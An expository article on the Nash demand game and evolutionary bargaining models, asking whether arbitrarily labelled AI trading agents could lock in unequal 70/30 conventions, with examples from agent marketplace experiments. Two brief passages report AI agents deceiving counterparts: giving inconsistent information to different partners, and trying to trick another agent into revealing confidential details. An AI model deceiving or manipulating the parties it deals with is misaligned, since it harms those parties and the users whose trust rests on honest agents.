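# Lock-in of biased bargaining conventions among AI agents in the Nash demand game

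## The Nash demand game and what makes a convention biased

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each claim a share of a surplus at the same time. If the claims add up to no more than the surplus, each player gets what it claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists and philosophers use the game to study how populations develop customs for dividing things, and why some of those customs favour one group. The same questions now arise for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, because they have begun to bargain with each other.

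In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Claude's developer, Anthropic, AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once trading began. One agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that it needed repairs and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In October 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times story that Anthropic was studying what "negotiation norms" agents should follow when they bargain with each other (*AI帮你讨价还价？*, 2026).

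If a seller would accept as little as $40 for a similar bike and a buyer would pay up to $90, the sale creates a gain of $50 for such agents to divide. The price determines how they split it. At $65, each side gets half. At $75, the seller gets 70 percent and the buyer 30 percent, and at $55 the shares are reversed.

A single lopsided price matters little, but agents that bargain thousands of times can learn what to expect from the other side. Suppose a marketplace randomly gives each agent a blue or green icon, and after a while blue agents expect 70 percent of the gain when they meet green agents, who expect 30 percent. Could that pattern continue only because of how the early dealings happened to go? If so, how long would it last, and what would end it? A pattern like this is locked in when the population will probably not leave it within the period that matters.

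### The payoff table and its three equilibria

The mathematician John Nash approached bargaining in two ways. In *The Bargaining Problem*, he imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed of each other's preferences, and worked out from general principles how they should divide a gain. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he added a model of the negotiation, in which each player chooses separately. The demand game belongs to this second approach.

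In principle, a player can demand any share. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) allow only a low demand of 30 percent, a half demand of 50 percent and a high demand of 70 percent. The table gives the resulting shares in percent, with the row player's share first.

| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
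| **Demand 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Demand 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could get more by changing its own demand alone. The pair (30, 70) is an equilibrium because the first player would get nothing if it asked for more than 30, and the second already gets 70, the highest demand allowed. The same reasoning with the players swapped applies to (70, 30). The pair (50, 50) is also an equilibrium because a player that raised its demand to 70 would get nothing, and one that lowered it to 30 would get 20 less.

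The other six cells fail the test. Where the demands add up to less than 100, at least one player could get more by demanding more. Where they add up to more than 100, at least one player could get 30 instead of nothing by lowering its demand to 30.

So the game has three equilibria in definite demands, and rationality alone does not determine which one the players reach. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that two rational players who each know the other to be rational may not reach an equilibrium at all. One may demand 70 because it expects the other to demand 30, while the other demands 50 because it expects 50. Each demand makes sense given what the player expects, but together they exceed the total, so both players get nothing. Even if each player knew what the other would demand, every division that uses up the whole would remain possible. Yet people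 who play the plain game in laboratories split equally, which, as Alexander and Skyrms note, rational-choice theory does not explain.

Theorists have proposed principles that would single out the equal split. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, identifies two classic justifications for it, one from Nash's axioms and one from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining. Axtell and colleagues are unconvinced by arguments that one equilibrium is uniquely plausible, and instead ask what a population would learn from its own dealings.

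### How a population learns a convention

Each agent in the model remembers what its last several partners demanded and uses the frequency of each demand to predict what the next partner will demand. It then makes its best reply, the demand with the highest expected payoff given that prediction. Say an agent remembers ten partners, of whom five demanded 70, three demanded 50 and two demanded 30. A demand of 30 always succeeds and brings 30. A demand of 50 succeeds against five partners in ten and brings 25 on average. A demand of 70 succeeds against two in ten and brings 14 on average. The best reply is 30, although the agent would have done better in a population that demanded less.

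A mutation is any departure from the demand that the learning rule prescribes, whatever its cause. An agent whose best reply to the demands it remembers is 50 might demand 70 because of a software fault, or because its operator wants to test the market. Axtell and colleagues model mutation by giving each agent a small probability of picking its demand at random. A random pick is sometimes the best reply, so an agent that picks at random 20 percent of the time departs from the rule only about 13 percent of the time.

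A convention is a pattern of demands that each agent has reason to keep as long as the others keep it. If every agent remembers only partners who demanded 50, every agent expects 50 and demands 50, so without mutation their memories and demands stay the same.

Who meets whom also matters. Axtell and colleagues draw pairs at random from the whole population. Under local interaction, each agent bargains only with a small, fixed set of neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms place 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player not on the edge bargains with the eight around it. A purchasing agent that always deals with the same eight suppliers is in a similar position.

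### Why labels matter

A label is a visible mark that lets agents tell groups apart but has no bearing on the surplus. The blue and green icons are labels. Axtell and colleagues call labels "tags" and give eye colour as an example. The name of the company that supplies an agent could also be a label, but only if the companies' agents are equally good at bargaining, since otherwise the name is evidence of how well the agent bargains.

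Without labels, a population cannot follow a rule such as "this group gets 70", because two agents that meet cannot tell which of them should demand 70 and which should demand 30. If all agents follow one rule, they all make the same demand, and 50 is the only demand that is a best reply to itself. The best reply to 30 is 70, and the best reply to 70 is 30.

An unlabelled population can still fail to settle on 50, because a mixture of agents demanding 70 and agents demanding 30 can sustain itself. Low demanders always get 30. High demanders get 70 only when they meet a low demander, so the two do equally well on average when three in seven agents demand 30 and four in seven demand 70. An agent that demanded 50 in this population would succeed only against low demanders and average about 21, so no agent has a reason to switch to 50. Because agents can't tell what a partner will demand, about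 a third of all pairs are two high demanders, who get nothing, and nearly a fifth are two low demanders, who leave 40 percent unclaimed. Altogether, the population wastes 40 percent of the surplus. Axtell and colleagues call this kind of state fractious. Some agents may do better than others for a while, but no recognisable group comes out ahead.

With colour labels, each agent can remember blue and green partners separately and base its demand on what partners of that colour have demanded before. Suppose agents of the same colour demand 50 of each other, while blue agents demand 70 of green ones and green agents demand 30 of blue ones. The two demands in every meeting then add up to exactly 100. With two groups of equal size and random pairing, about half of all meetings are between agents of different colours, so blue agents average about 60 and green agents about 40. In some of Axtell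 and colleagues' simulations, populations that started without this pattern developed it by chance.

### What makes a convention biased

A biased convention gives one group a larger share even though the groups do not differ in need, contribution or skill. Under such a convention in the three-demand game, members of one group demand 70 and members of the other demand 30 whenever they meet, and each demand is the best reply to the other. O'Connor (2022) calls this a discriminatory convention in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*.

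Swapping the groups is one way to check whether a convention is biased. Under Alexander and Skyrms's principle of equity, switching two recipients in symmetric positions should not change the division. A biased convention violates this principle because the shares depend only on the agents' icons. The mirror image, with green agents getting 70, would be just as stable, so only the population's history explains why blue agents get the larger share.

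Many unequal deals have other causes, most commonly a difference in outside options, meaning what each side gets if the bargain fails. In the bike example, if the seller already has another offer of $60, the gain from this sale is $30, the difference between $60 and the buyer's limit of $90. A price of $75 divides that gain equally. Without the other offer, the same price gave the seller 70 percent of the gain, so an observer who sees only prices cannot tell the two cases apart.

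Game theorists often treat unequal outside options as a form of power, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, brought threats into the analysis. O'Connor reviews models in which the group with the better outside option more often ends up making the high demand, though chance events in learning sometimes leave it with less. She also describes a model in which a group's bargaining advantage improves its later outside option. In that model, an inequality that began by chance comes to rest on a real difference in outside options, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to tell convention from power.

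Differences in skill or attitude to risk can also make a deal favor one side, even without a convention. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that its stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than its weaker one. In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

A biased convention is also different from prejudice. Suppose one blue agent has a built-in tendency to demand 70 from green agents, in a population where everyone else splits equally. Green agents expect 50 and demand 50, so the two claims add up to 120 and the prejudiced agent gets nothing from them. Its bias lowers its payoff and creates no convention. Where the biased convention already holds, even a blue agent without any prejudice does best by demanding 70, because its green partners demand 30. According to O'Connor, these models only need agents to notice the categories, condition their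 behaviour on them, and learn to do what benefits themselves. They don't require ill will or coercion.

Unlike the fractious state, a biased convention wastes nothing, because the shares add up to 100, as they do under equal division. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), a paper on AI agents that propose divisions of resources, uses the standard term "Pareto efficient" for such an outcome, in which no reallocation can improve one party's position without worsening another's. Moving to an equal split would take 20 from every blue agent in each mixed dealing. The first agents to try it, blue or green, would also lose. A green agent that demands 50 while blue agents still demand 70 gets nothing instead of 30. A blue agent that demands only 50 loses 20, and nobody receives the difference, since its green partner still asks for 30. A marketplace operator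 who tracked completed deals or total value would see no cause for concern, because both figures would be as high as under equal division.

### What the game leaves out

The folding bike sale shows that the demand game omits the bargaining that can follow incompatible demands. In the round-number version of the sale, the seller's opening price of $75 and the buyer's $55 correspond to two demands of 70 percent. Both sides would get nothing in the demand game, but in the actual sale the seller's agent proposed $65 and the buyer's agent accepted. This matters for lock-in because the prospect of getting nothing keeps the disadvantaged side at 30 percent. If the only consequence of a refused demand is another message, asking for 50 percent is much less risky.

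Messages also let agents make new arrangements. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that bid against each other, reports that agents used private channels, formed coalitions and considered their reputations. In one example, an agent proposed taking turns on a continuing basis. In the demand game, two agents that alternate between 70 and 30 average 50 each. Messages can also mislead, and some agents in the study gave different partners inconsistent information.

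Players in the demand game know the size of the surplus, but real agents have to guess at the other side's limits and sometimes at their own user's wishes. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for employees, attributed most of the market's shortfall to what agents did not know about the people they represented. Agents can also gain by extracting the other side's private information. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations, and 凤凰网 describes one in which an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing confidential details.

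Researchers can study these features separately. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses alternating-offer bargaining games that can include or omit messages and knowledge of the other player's patience. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the Nash demand game, played for 100 tokens, and separate games for alternating offers, negotiation over several issues and non-binding talk.

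Researchers still use the simple game partly because its structure is common. O'Connor lists trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework as cases that researchers have modelled with it. In each case, there are many ways to divide, the parties rank them differently, and too much aggression ruins the bargain. One can also read a demand, as Alexander and Skyrms do, as the bottom line that a player brings to a longer negotiation.

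The better reason for the omissions is that they isolate a cause. When two groups start out identical, with no difference in power, skill or information, and still end up at 70 and 30, only their history can account for it. A richer model would allow several explanations and be harder to analyse. Even in the bare game, ten unlabelled agents that each remember ten past demands can be in about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> different states, by Axtell and colleagues' count.

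## Basins of attraction and the conventions that last in the long run

A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which learning without mutation leads to it. A convention with a large basin is likely to arise. Whether it lasts depends on how easily mutations can push the population out of the basin, which theorists work out with a different method.

### Where random starts lead

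Alexander and Skyrms measured basins by simulation. Their players have no labels, meet strangers at random and divide ten dimes. The population follows the replicator dynamics instead of making best replies. This rule comes from biology and also describes imitation. The next generation's share of players making a demand equals the current share times that demand's average payoff, divided by the population's average payoff, so demands that earn more than average become more common and demands that earn less become rarer.

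The 30/50/70 game shows how this rule creates basins. If a third of the players make each demand, those who demand 30 earn 30, those who demand 50 earn about 33 on average, and those who demand 70 earn about 23. In the next generation, about 35 percent of players demand 30, 38 percent demand 50 and 27 percent demand 70. The share demanding 50 keeps growing until it takes over the population. If instead 40 percent start by demanding 30, 10 percent demand 50 and 50 percent demand 70, the average payoffs are 30, 25 and 28. Demands of 50 then do worst and die out, which leaves a mixture of players demanding 30 and 70.

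Alexander and Skyrms ran the ten-dime game from 100,000 random starting points, with these results:

| Final state | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| Mixture of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| Mixture of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| Mixture of 1 and 9 | 38 |
| Mixture of 0 and 10 | 0 |

In the mixture of four and six, two thirds of the players demand four dimes and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get it, and those who demand six succeed in two meetings out of three, so both groups average four dimes. A player who demanded five would succeed as often as those who demand six but average only 3.3, so demands for half cannot spread.

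Like the fractious mixture of 30 and 70, this one wastes surplus. In one of every nine meetings both players demand six, and in four of every nine both demand four, so on average a fifth of the surplus is lost. More extreme mixtures waste more, because every player's average payoff equals the low demand, which is smaller in those mixtures.

Other versions of the game gave similar results. Whether players divided quarters, dimes or pennies, 57 to 63 percent of random starts led to equal division. The second-largest basin always belonged to the mixture of demands closest to equality, which is 49 and 51 for a hundred pennies.

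Equal division is therefore the most likely result, but more than a third of the starting points lead to other outcomes. These percentages are probabilities only if populations start at random. A marketplace whose first agents all came from a trade with hard bargaining habits would start in one particular region, and the average over all regions would be of little use in predicting its outcome.

### Young's model, step by step

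Labels remove the need for a wasteful mixture. Blue and green agents can settle on any of three conventions with each other: an equal split, a 70/30 split favouring blue agents, or a 70/30 split favouring green agents.

The economist Peyton Young, who later worked on the class model with Axtell and Epstein, developed a way to find out which convention survives mutation. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, a population will typically play one equilibrium almost all of the time over the long run. Young applied the method to bargaining in a second paper the same year. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2024), in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits*, use the same learning rule with just three demands. It works as follows:

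1. Chance picks one agent from each group, and the two play the demand game once.
2. A shared record keeps the most recent dealings and drops the oldest one each time.
3. Before making a demand, each agent looks at a random sample of the other group's recorded demands and makes its best reply to that sample. If two demands are equally good, it may choose either.
4. With a small probability, an agent ignores its sample and picks one of the three demands at random.

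The shared record resembles a marketplace's public trading history. In Axtell and colleagues' model, by contrast, each agent remembers only its own partners.

Without mutation, the random picks in step 4, each convention would be permanent. Bilancini and colleagues also prove that a population without mutation always reaches one of the three conventions if no sample covers more than half of the record. From any other state, there is some chance that agents will keep drawing similar samples until each side's demands become uniform and the two sides' demands are compatible.

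Mutations make it possible to leave any convention. The more mutations this takes at minimum, the harder the convention is to leave. If each agent mutates with probability ε, an exit that takes three mutations close together has a probability of roughly ε<sup>3</sup>, and one that takes four has a probability of roughly ε<sup>4</sup>. If ε is 1 in 100, the extra mutation makes the exit about a hundred times rarer.

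### Every way out of the three conventions

In the convention where blue agents demand 70 and green agents demand 30, a few green agents may demand 50 by mutation. If these demands make up a share *p* of a blue agent's sample, demanding 70 brings it 70 × (1 − *p*) on average, while demanding 50 always brings it 50. The two are equally good when *p* is 2/7. In a sample of ten, a blue agent that sees two demands of 50 still demands 70, which brings it 56 on average. If it sees three, demanding 70 brings it only 49 on average, so it demands 50.

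The rest can happen without further mutation. If blue agents keep drawing samples that contain the three unusual demands, their own demands of 50 start to fill the record. Green agents that sample those demands reply with 50, and the population reaches the equal split. Three mutations are the minimum for this shift, but often the three demands will drop out of the record first and the old convention will recover.

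If the population starts at the equal split and blue demands of 70 make up a share *q* of a green agent's sample, demanding 50 gives that agent an expected 50 × (1 − *q*), while demanding 30 always gives 30. The two are equally good when *q* is 2/5, or four demands in ten. Since agents may break ties either way, four mutations can be enough to make a green agent switch to 30.

An agent used to getting 70 and an agent used to getting 50 both give way by asking for 20 less. A failed bargain costs the first agent 70 but the second only 50, so the first backs down after fewer failures, when they make up 20/70 of its sample, compared with 20/50 for the second.

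There are other ways out, which Bilancini and colleagues' formulas cover. With samples of ten, they give these figures:

| From | To | Mutation | Share of sample needed | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Equal split | Disadvantaged agents demand 50 | 2/7 | 3 |
| 70/30 | Equal split | Favoured agents demand 50 | 3/5 | 6 |
| 70/30 | Reversed split | Favoured agents demand 30 | 3/7 | 5 |
| 70/30 | Reversed split | Disadvantaged agents demand 70 | 4/7 | 6 |
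| Equal split | 70/30, either way | One group's agents demand 70 | 2/5 | 4 |
| Equal split | 70/30, either way | One group's agents demand 30 | 5/7 | 8 |

Combining different mutations doesn't lower the minimum number needed, so the population can leave a 70/30 convention with three mutations but needs four to leave the equal split.

The easiest way out of the 70/30 convention starts with green agents asking for more, after which blue agents give way. In a different game that Young (1996) analyses in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, the disadvantaged side is the first to adapt. Husbands and wives in this game need to agree on who controls property. Sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other spouse 1, joint ownership gives each 3, and disagreement gives both nothing. A spouse who gets 1 will try joint ownership once a quarter of the other group proposes it, but three eighths of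 the other group must deviate before anyone will abandon joint ownership. Young argues that extreme norms leave one group so dissatisfied that a few shocks are enough to make it try something else.

The demand game differs because a low demand is safe. A green agent that asks for 30 gets it even if its partner has become more generous, so asking for more becomes worthwhile only when its sample of ten includes six blue demands of 50. But in a very lopsided split, the disadvantaged side has so little to lose that it changes its demand first. Under a 90/10 convention, green agents will try 50 once two of the ten blue agents they sample do, while blue agents would need to see five green demands of 50 before lowering their own demands.

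### The tree argument

With three conventions, the population can move from one to another directly or through the third, so the calculation has to include every route. Young adapted a method from the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell to do this. With only two conventions, it would be enough to compare how hard it is to move in each direction.

A tree has one of the three conventions as its root and an arrow from each of the other two to another convention, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. Each arrow's weight is the smallest number of mutations that can produce that move. The convention at the root of the tree with the lowest total weight is stochastically stable, which means that the population spends almost all of its time there in the very long run as mutations become very rare.

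Each of the three conventions can be the root of three trees, so there are nine trees in total. Of the trees rooted at the equal split, the one with the lowest resistance has an arrow from each unequal convention directly to the equal split, for a total resistance of 3 + 3 = 6. In each of the other two, one unequal convention leads to the other, which then leads to the equal split, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8.

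For the convention that favours blue agents, the tree with the least resistance runs from the green-favouring convention to equality and then to the blue-favouring convention, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. The other two trees each total 9. The totals for the green-favouring convention are the same, with the colours swapped. The minimum for equality is 6, which is lower than 7, so equality is the convention that lasts in the long run.

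The mutation counts for the moves in a tree are added together because the probabilities of those moves multiply. The share of time that a population spends in a convention depends on the probabilities of that convention's trees, and when mutations are rare, the tree with the fewest mutations contributes the most. The equal split's tree has a probability of about ε<sup>6</sup> and each unequal convention's tree about ε<sup>7</sup>, so the ratio of time spent in equality to time spent in either unequal convention grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε as the mutation rate ε falls. At any given mutation rate, the exact ratio also depends on factors that the mutation count leaves out, such as how often agents draw the right samples.

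Very short samples can remove equality's advantage. With samples of five, the exit thresholds of 2/7 and 2/5 of the sample both round up to two mutations. The minimum tree for each of the three conventions then requires four mutations, so the theory does not single one out. Bilancini and colleagues note that rounding can produce such ties.

### The radius-coradius test

Ellison (2000) introduced a test in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* that often makes drawing trees unnecessary. A convention's radius is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin. Its coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach the convention from the state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable.

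The equal split passes this test. Its radius is 4 and its coradius is 3, since three mutations can bring the population there from either unequal convention. The blue-favouring convention fails, with a radius of 3 and a coradius of 5, the number of mutations needed to move there directly from its mirror image. Failing the test does not by itself rule a convention out, but the tree argument has already ruled this one out.

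Ellison also defined a modified coradius, which accounts for conventions where the population can stop along the way. As Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a large change happens much sooner if it can take place in steps than if all the mutations have to occur together. The modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each convention the population passes through. Moving from one unequal convention to the other by way of equality takes 3 + 4 mutations, but subtracting equality's radius of 4 gives a modified total of 3.

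### Many possible demands and the Nash bargaining solution

Steps matter more when agents can make many different demands. Suppose agents can demand any whole percentage and draw samples of 1,000 demands. Favoured agents would drop from 70 to 50 in one step only if their sample contained at least 286 demands of 50 from the other side. They would drop from 70 to 69 after seeing only 15 demands of 31, because giving up one point is worthwhile once more than one bargain in 70 fails.

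The disadvantaged side is harder to move. Its agents would drop from 30 to 29 only if at least 34 partners in the sample demanded 71. So the easier move is towards the middle, and the same is true at 69, 68 and so on. At the equal split, shifting either side by one point takes 20 mutations, and no other division takes more to leave by its easiest route.

Young's general result is that when the possible demands are close together, the stochastically stable division is close to the Nash bargaining solution. That solution maximizes the product of the two sides' utilities, measured from what each would get without a deal. If utility is the share received, an equal split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 and a 70/30 split gives 70 × 30 = 2,100. Nash derived the solution from principles for rational bargainers, but the agents in Young's model end up near the same division even though they only react to samples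 of past demands.

When the two sides' samples differ in size, the sample sizes become weights in the product, as Sawa (2021) notes in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*. If blue agents sample 15 dealings and green agents sample 10, and both value each percentage point equally, the predicted division is close to 60/40 in favour of blue agents. Blue agents give way less readily because a few unusual demands make up a smaller part of a larger sample.

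### When groups differ, unequal division can be the stable one

Different sample sizes matter in the three-demand game too. With samples of 15 for blue agents and 10 for green ones, it takes five mutations to move from the blue-favouring convention to equality, but only four to move back. The minimum number of mutations in a tree is now 7 for the blue-favouring convention, 8 for the equal split and 9 for the green-favouring convention, so the blue-favouring 70/30 split has become stochastically stable. Apart from rounding, the split favouring a group is stochastically stable whenever that group's samples are more than 1.4 times as long as the other's.

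Young's general formula would give the wrong answer here, because the equal split still has a slightly larger weighted product than 70/30 with weights of 15 and 10. Bilancini and colleagues found other cases where the two methods disagree. The disagreement arises because three demands are too few to allow the small steps on which Young's result depends.

They also found that milder inequality can be harder to get rid of. If the unequal demands are 40 and 60, the unequal split becomes stable when one side's sample is only 1.2 times as long as the other's. If they are 20 and 80, no difference in sample size is enough, because the disadvantaged agents have so little to lose that they start demanding 80 once a few favoured agents make low demands by mutation. By the formulas in the paper, this protection of the equal split disappears when the low demand is above about 29 percent, so it doesn't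 cover a 30/70 split. An operator that banned extreme splits but allowed moderate ones could therefore replace a stable equal split with a stable unequal one.

Other differences between the groups have similar effects. Suppose blue agents value every percentage point equally, while green agents value each additional point less than the one before, with utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash bargaining solution then gives blue agents two thirds, because green agents are less willing to risk getting nothing and so concede sooner.

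In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, Robles (2003) added a discount factor to Young's model. The discount factor is the value an agent places on a future payoff relative to an immediate one. It acts as a bargaining weight, so the more patient group gets the larger share.

In Sawa's model, a better outside option can raise or lower a group's share. Agents give up their outside option when they enter the bargain, and they count getting less than that option as a loss. A group with a much better option gets more than half, but a group with a slightly better one can get less than half, because the fear of getting less than it gave up makes it more willing to back down.

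Agents who receive more of the unclaimed surplus can end up with a smaller share in the long run. In *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994), agents take part of whatever the two demands leave unclaimed. If blue agents always get the entire remainder, a blue agent loses nothing by lowering its demand when its partner's demand stays the same, because it receives the difference as part of the remainder. One high green demand in its sample is therefore enough to make it ask for less. Green agents learn from this and raise their demands, and over time the blue agents' share shrinks. If blue agents got half of the remainder and green agents got none, the predicted long-run share for blue agents would be about one third.

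Between identical groups, a 70/30 convention is biased, and mutations favour its eventual replacement by an equal split. If blue agents have longer records or more patience, mutations may instead restore the 70/30 split after it breaks down. Whether that split is biased depends on whether the difference in records or patience counts as skill. Either way, the difference helps sustain the inequality, so removing the inequality would require changing that difference rather than waiting.

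### Agents that respond to each other's strategies

Young's agents know only what others have demanded in the past. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added agents that work out the other side's best reply and respond to that instead. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, take this and related work to suggest that Young's result survives small changes to the model.

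Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 unlabelled agents that copied successful strategies, with occasional mutation. When every strategy was a fixed demand, the population quickly settled on equal division. Equal division did not last when they added a responsive strategy, which recognises the partner's strategy before bargaining. A responsive agent takes whatever a partner with a fixed demand leaves, and splits equally with another responsive agent. With this strategy available, the population went through repeated spells of disagreement and unequal demands over runs of 50,000 periods.

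The payoffs suggest why. In a population made up only of responsive agents and agents that always demand half, everyone gets half, so the number of responsive agents can drift upwards. Once they make up more than half of the population, an agent that always demands nearly everything can do better than average, because responsive partners accept its demand. Equality in this model depends on having enough agents that won't accept less than half. An AI agent that could read its partner's bargaining instructions and always chose its best response to them would be responsive in this sense.

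### The long run may take too long

Even where equality is stochastically stable, the population may take a very long time to reach it. For the game with samples of ten, Ellison's method gives an estimate of the expected time to move from an unequal convention to equality, which grows in proportion to (1/ε)<sup>3</sup> as the mutation rate ε falls. Halving the mutation rate makes the wait about eight times as long.

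Longer samples make this much worse. With samples of 100, it takes 29 mutations to move from the 70/30 split to equality and 40 to move back. This gives equality a clearer advantage, but halving the mutation rate now makes the wait more than 500 million times as long. A change that makes the long-run prediction more certain can therefore also make the wait too long for the prediction to come true in practice. In other models, agents respond to the whole population instead of a sample, and Weidenholzer points out that the number of mutations needed then grows with the population's size.

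Alexander and Skyrms make the same objection to using stochastic stability to explain why people divide things equally, calling it an explanation that "lives at infinity". In the mixture of four and six, two thirds of players demand four. Demanding five does better than demanding four only once more than 80 percent of players demand five or less. In a population of 10,000, another 1,334 players would therefore have to switch from six to five at the same time. If each of the 3,333 players who demand six had a 1 percent chance of trying five in a given round, about 33 would do so.

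Weidenholzer uses the term "medium-run-stable" for states that are not stochastically stable but that agents will not leave through learning alone. A 70/30 convention between identical groups is one example. The theory predicts that an equal split will replace it, but not how long this will take. It could take a thousand dealings or more than will ever occur in the marketplace, so researchers have had to measure the waiting times in simulations.

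## How arbitrary labels produce unequal conventions that persist

Axtell and colleagues simulated bargaining between two groups that differed only in colour. Each run had 50 dark agents and 50 light ones, who could demand 30, 50 or 70. In every period the program drew 50 random pairs, so each agent bargained once per period on average. Agents remembered 20 past demands and the colours of the partners who made them, and chose their own demand at random 20 percent of the time.

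Each run began from a different random state. Four of them led to these patterns:

| Periods elapsed | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| 150 | Equal split | Fractious | Equal split |
| 225 | Equal split | Equal split | Dark 70, light 30 |
| 260 | Equal split | Fractious | Dark 70, light 30 |

The third run produced a biased convention within 11,250 dealings. The convention persisted because there were too few random picks to change anyone's best reply. A dark agent facing a light agent could expect about 61 by demanding 70, but about 47 by demanding 50. The light agent got 30 by demanding 30, but could expect about 7 by demanding 50.

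In the fourth run, dark agents agreed among themselves, but light agents did not. Light agents gave way to dark agents, and when they met each other, some demanded 70 and others settled for 30. Excluding random picks, light agents averaged about 30 both with dark agents and with each other, while dark agents averaged 60. Light agents could each have gained 20 more per meeting with each other without taking anything from dark agents, but none could achieve this by changing only its own demand.

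Axtell and colleagues describe this state as a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite. In the model, an agent's memories of one colour play no part in its predictions about the other, so the light agents' division did not cause their losses to the dark agents, though the phrase might suggest it did.

### Why the waits are so long

To find out how long the fractious state can last, Axtell and colleagues started ten unlabelled agents in it and set the rate of random picks at 10 percent. They counted the periods until demands for 50 made up at least 90 percent of every agent's memory. This took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 demands, and about a million when they remembered 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents, and in one run with 100 agents the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods.

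A biased convention shows where the exponential growth comes from. A favoured agent lowers its demand from 70 to 50 only when 50s make up more than 2/7 of what it remembers. If disadvantaged agents pick at random 10 percent of the time, they demand 50 in one dealing out of 30. The chance that a favoured agent's memory contains enough of these demands at a given moment falls steeply as the memory gets longer:

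| Demands remembered | 50s needed | Chance of having them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | About 1 in 270 |
| 20 | 6 | About 1 in 28,000 |
| 40 | 12 | About 1 in 230 million |

The number of unusual demands needed grows in proportion to the memory, and each further one makes the coincidence many times less likely.

Population size matters because one agent's change in demand has little effect on the others. Disadvantaged agents have reason to demand 50 only when about 60 percent of the favoured agents they meet also demand 50. That means three favoured agents in a group of five, but 30 in a group of 50. Each of these agents learns only from its own dealings. In Young's model, which has a shared record, the same three unusual demands can influence every favoured agent that draws them, so the number of mutations needed does not depend on population size.

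Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long the class-like state lasts among labelled agents. Even with settings that should have made exits easy (ten agents of each colour, a memory length of ten and random choices 10 percent of the time), exits were too rare to study systematically. Unlabelled agents had needed only about a thousand periods on average to leave the fractious state under favourable settings.

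One reason for the difference is that partners in the fractious state already behave differently from each other. An agent with a memory of ten may remember four demands of 30 and four of 70, in which case two demands of 50 are enough to make 50 as good a reply as any. A favoured agent under a biased convention remembers only 30s, apart from mutations, and needs three 50s before 50 is as good a reply as any.

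Calculating the expected duration of these regimes directly was not feasible either, because the model has too many possible states. Axtell and colleagues left it as an open problem.

### When a convention counts as locked in

Random picks can eventually take the population from any state to any other, which makes the process ergodic. Axtell and colleagues therefore ask whether the population is likely to leave a convention within the society's lifetime. If leaving takes *W* periods on average and the society lasts a much shorter time *T*, the chance of leaving is roughly *T*/*W*. They say the system has "effective broken ergodicity" if this chance is below a small threshold, such as 0.001.

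A convention counts as locked in over a given number of periods if the population has less than a 0.001 chance of leaving it in that time. Other cutoffs are possible, and this one is strict. If the population takes a million periods on average to leave a convention, that convention is locked in only over spans shorter than 1,000 periods.

The criterion depends on the number of interactions, so over the same period a convention can be locked in for people but not for AI agents. Axtell and colleagues remark that a million interactions per agent is out of reach in human societies. A person who bargained ten times a day would need about 274 years to reach that number, while a software agent that bargained once a minute would need less than two. In one month, the person would have about 300 interactions, and the chance of an exit would be below 0.001. The software agent would have about 43,000,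 and the chance would be about 0.04.

Faster dealing therefore shortens lock-in if nothing else changes. But software agents can also have longer memories and deal in larger populations, and both lengthen lock-in exponentially. The effect can be large, as the run with 100 agents suggests. If a state takes a billion periods to leave on average, agents that deal once a minute stay locked in for about 1,900 years on average.

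By this standard, the original simulations make it likely that biased conventions lock in, but do not establish it. The standard requires measuring a waiting time, and Axtell and colleagues did so only for the fractious state.

### Whether inequality emerges or only persists

A convention that is hard to leave may also be hard to reach. Axtell and colleagues show single runs and do not report how often each pattern arose. In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011) repeated the simulations with 100 agents and memories of 20, and the unequal states never appeared. They contacted Axtell to check that they were using the same decision rule. Unequal conventions did arise when they used ten agents of each colour, with memories of five and random choices 5 percent of the time, but equality was still much more common.

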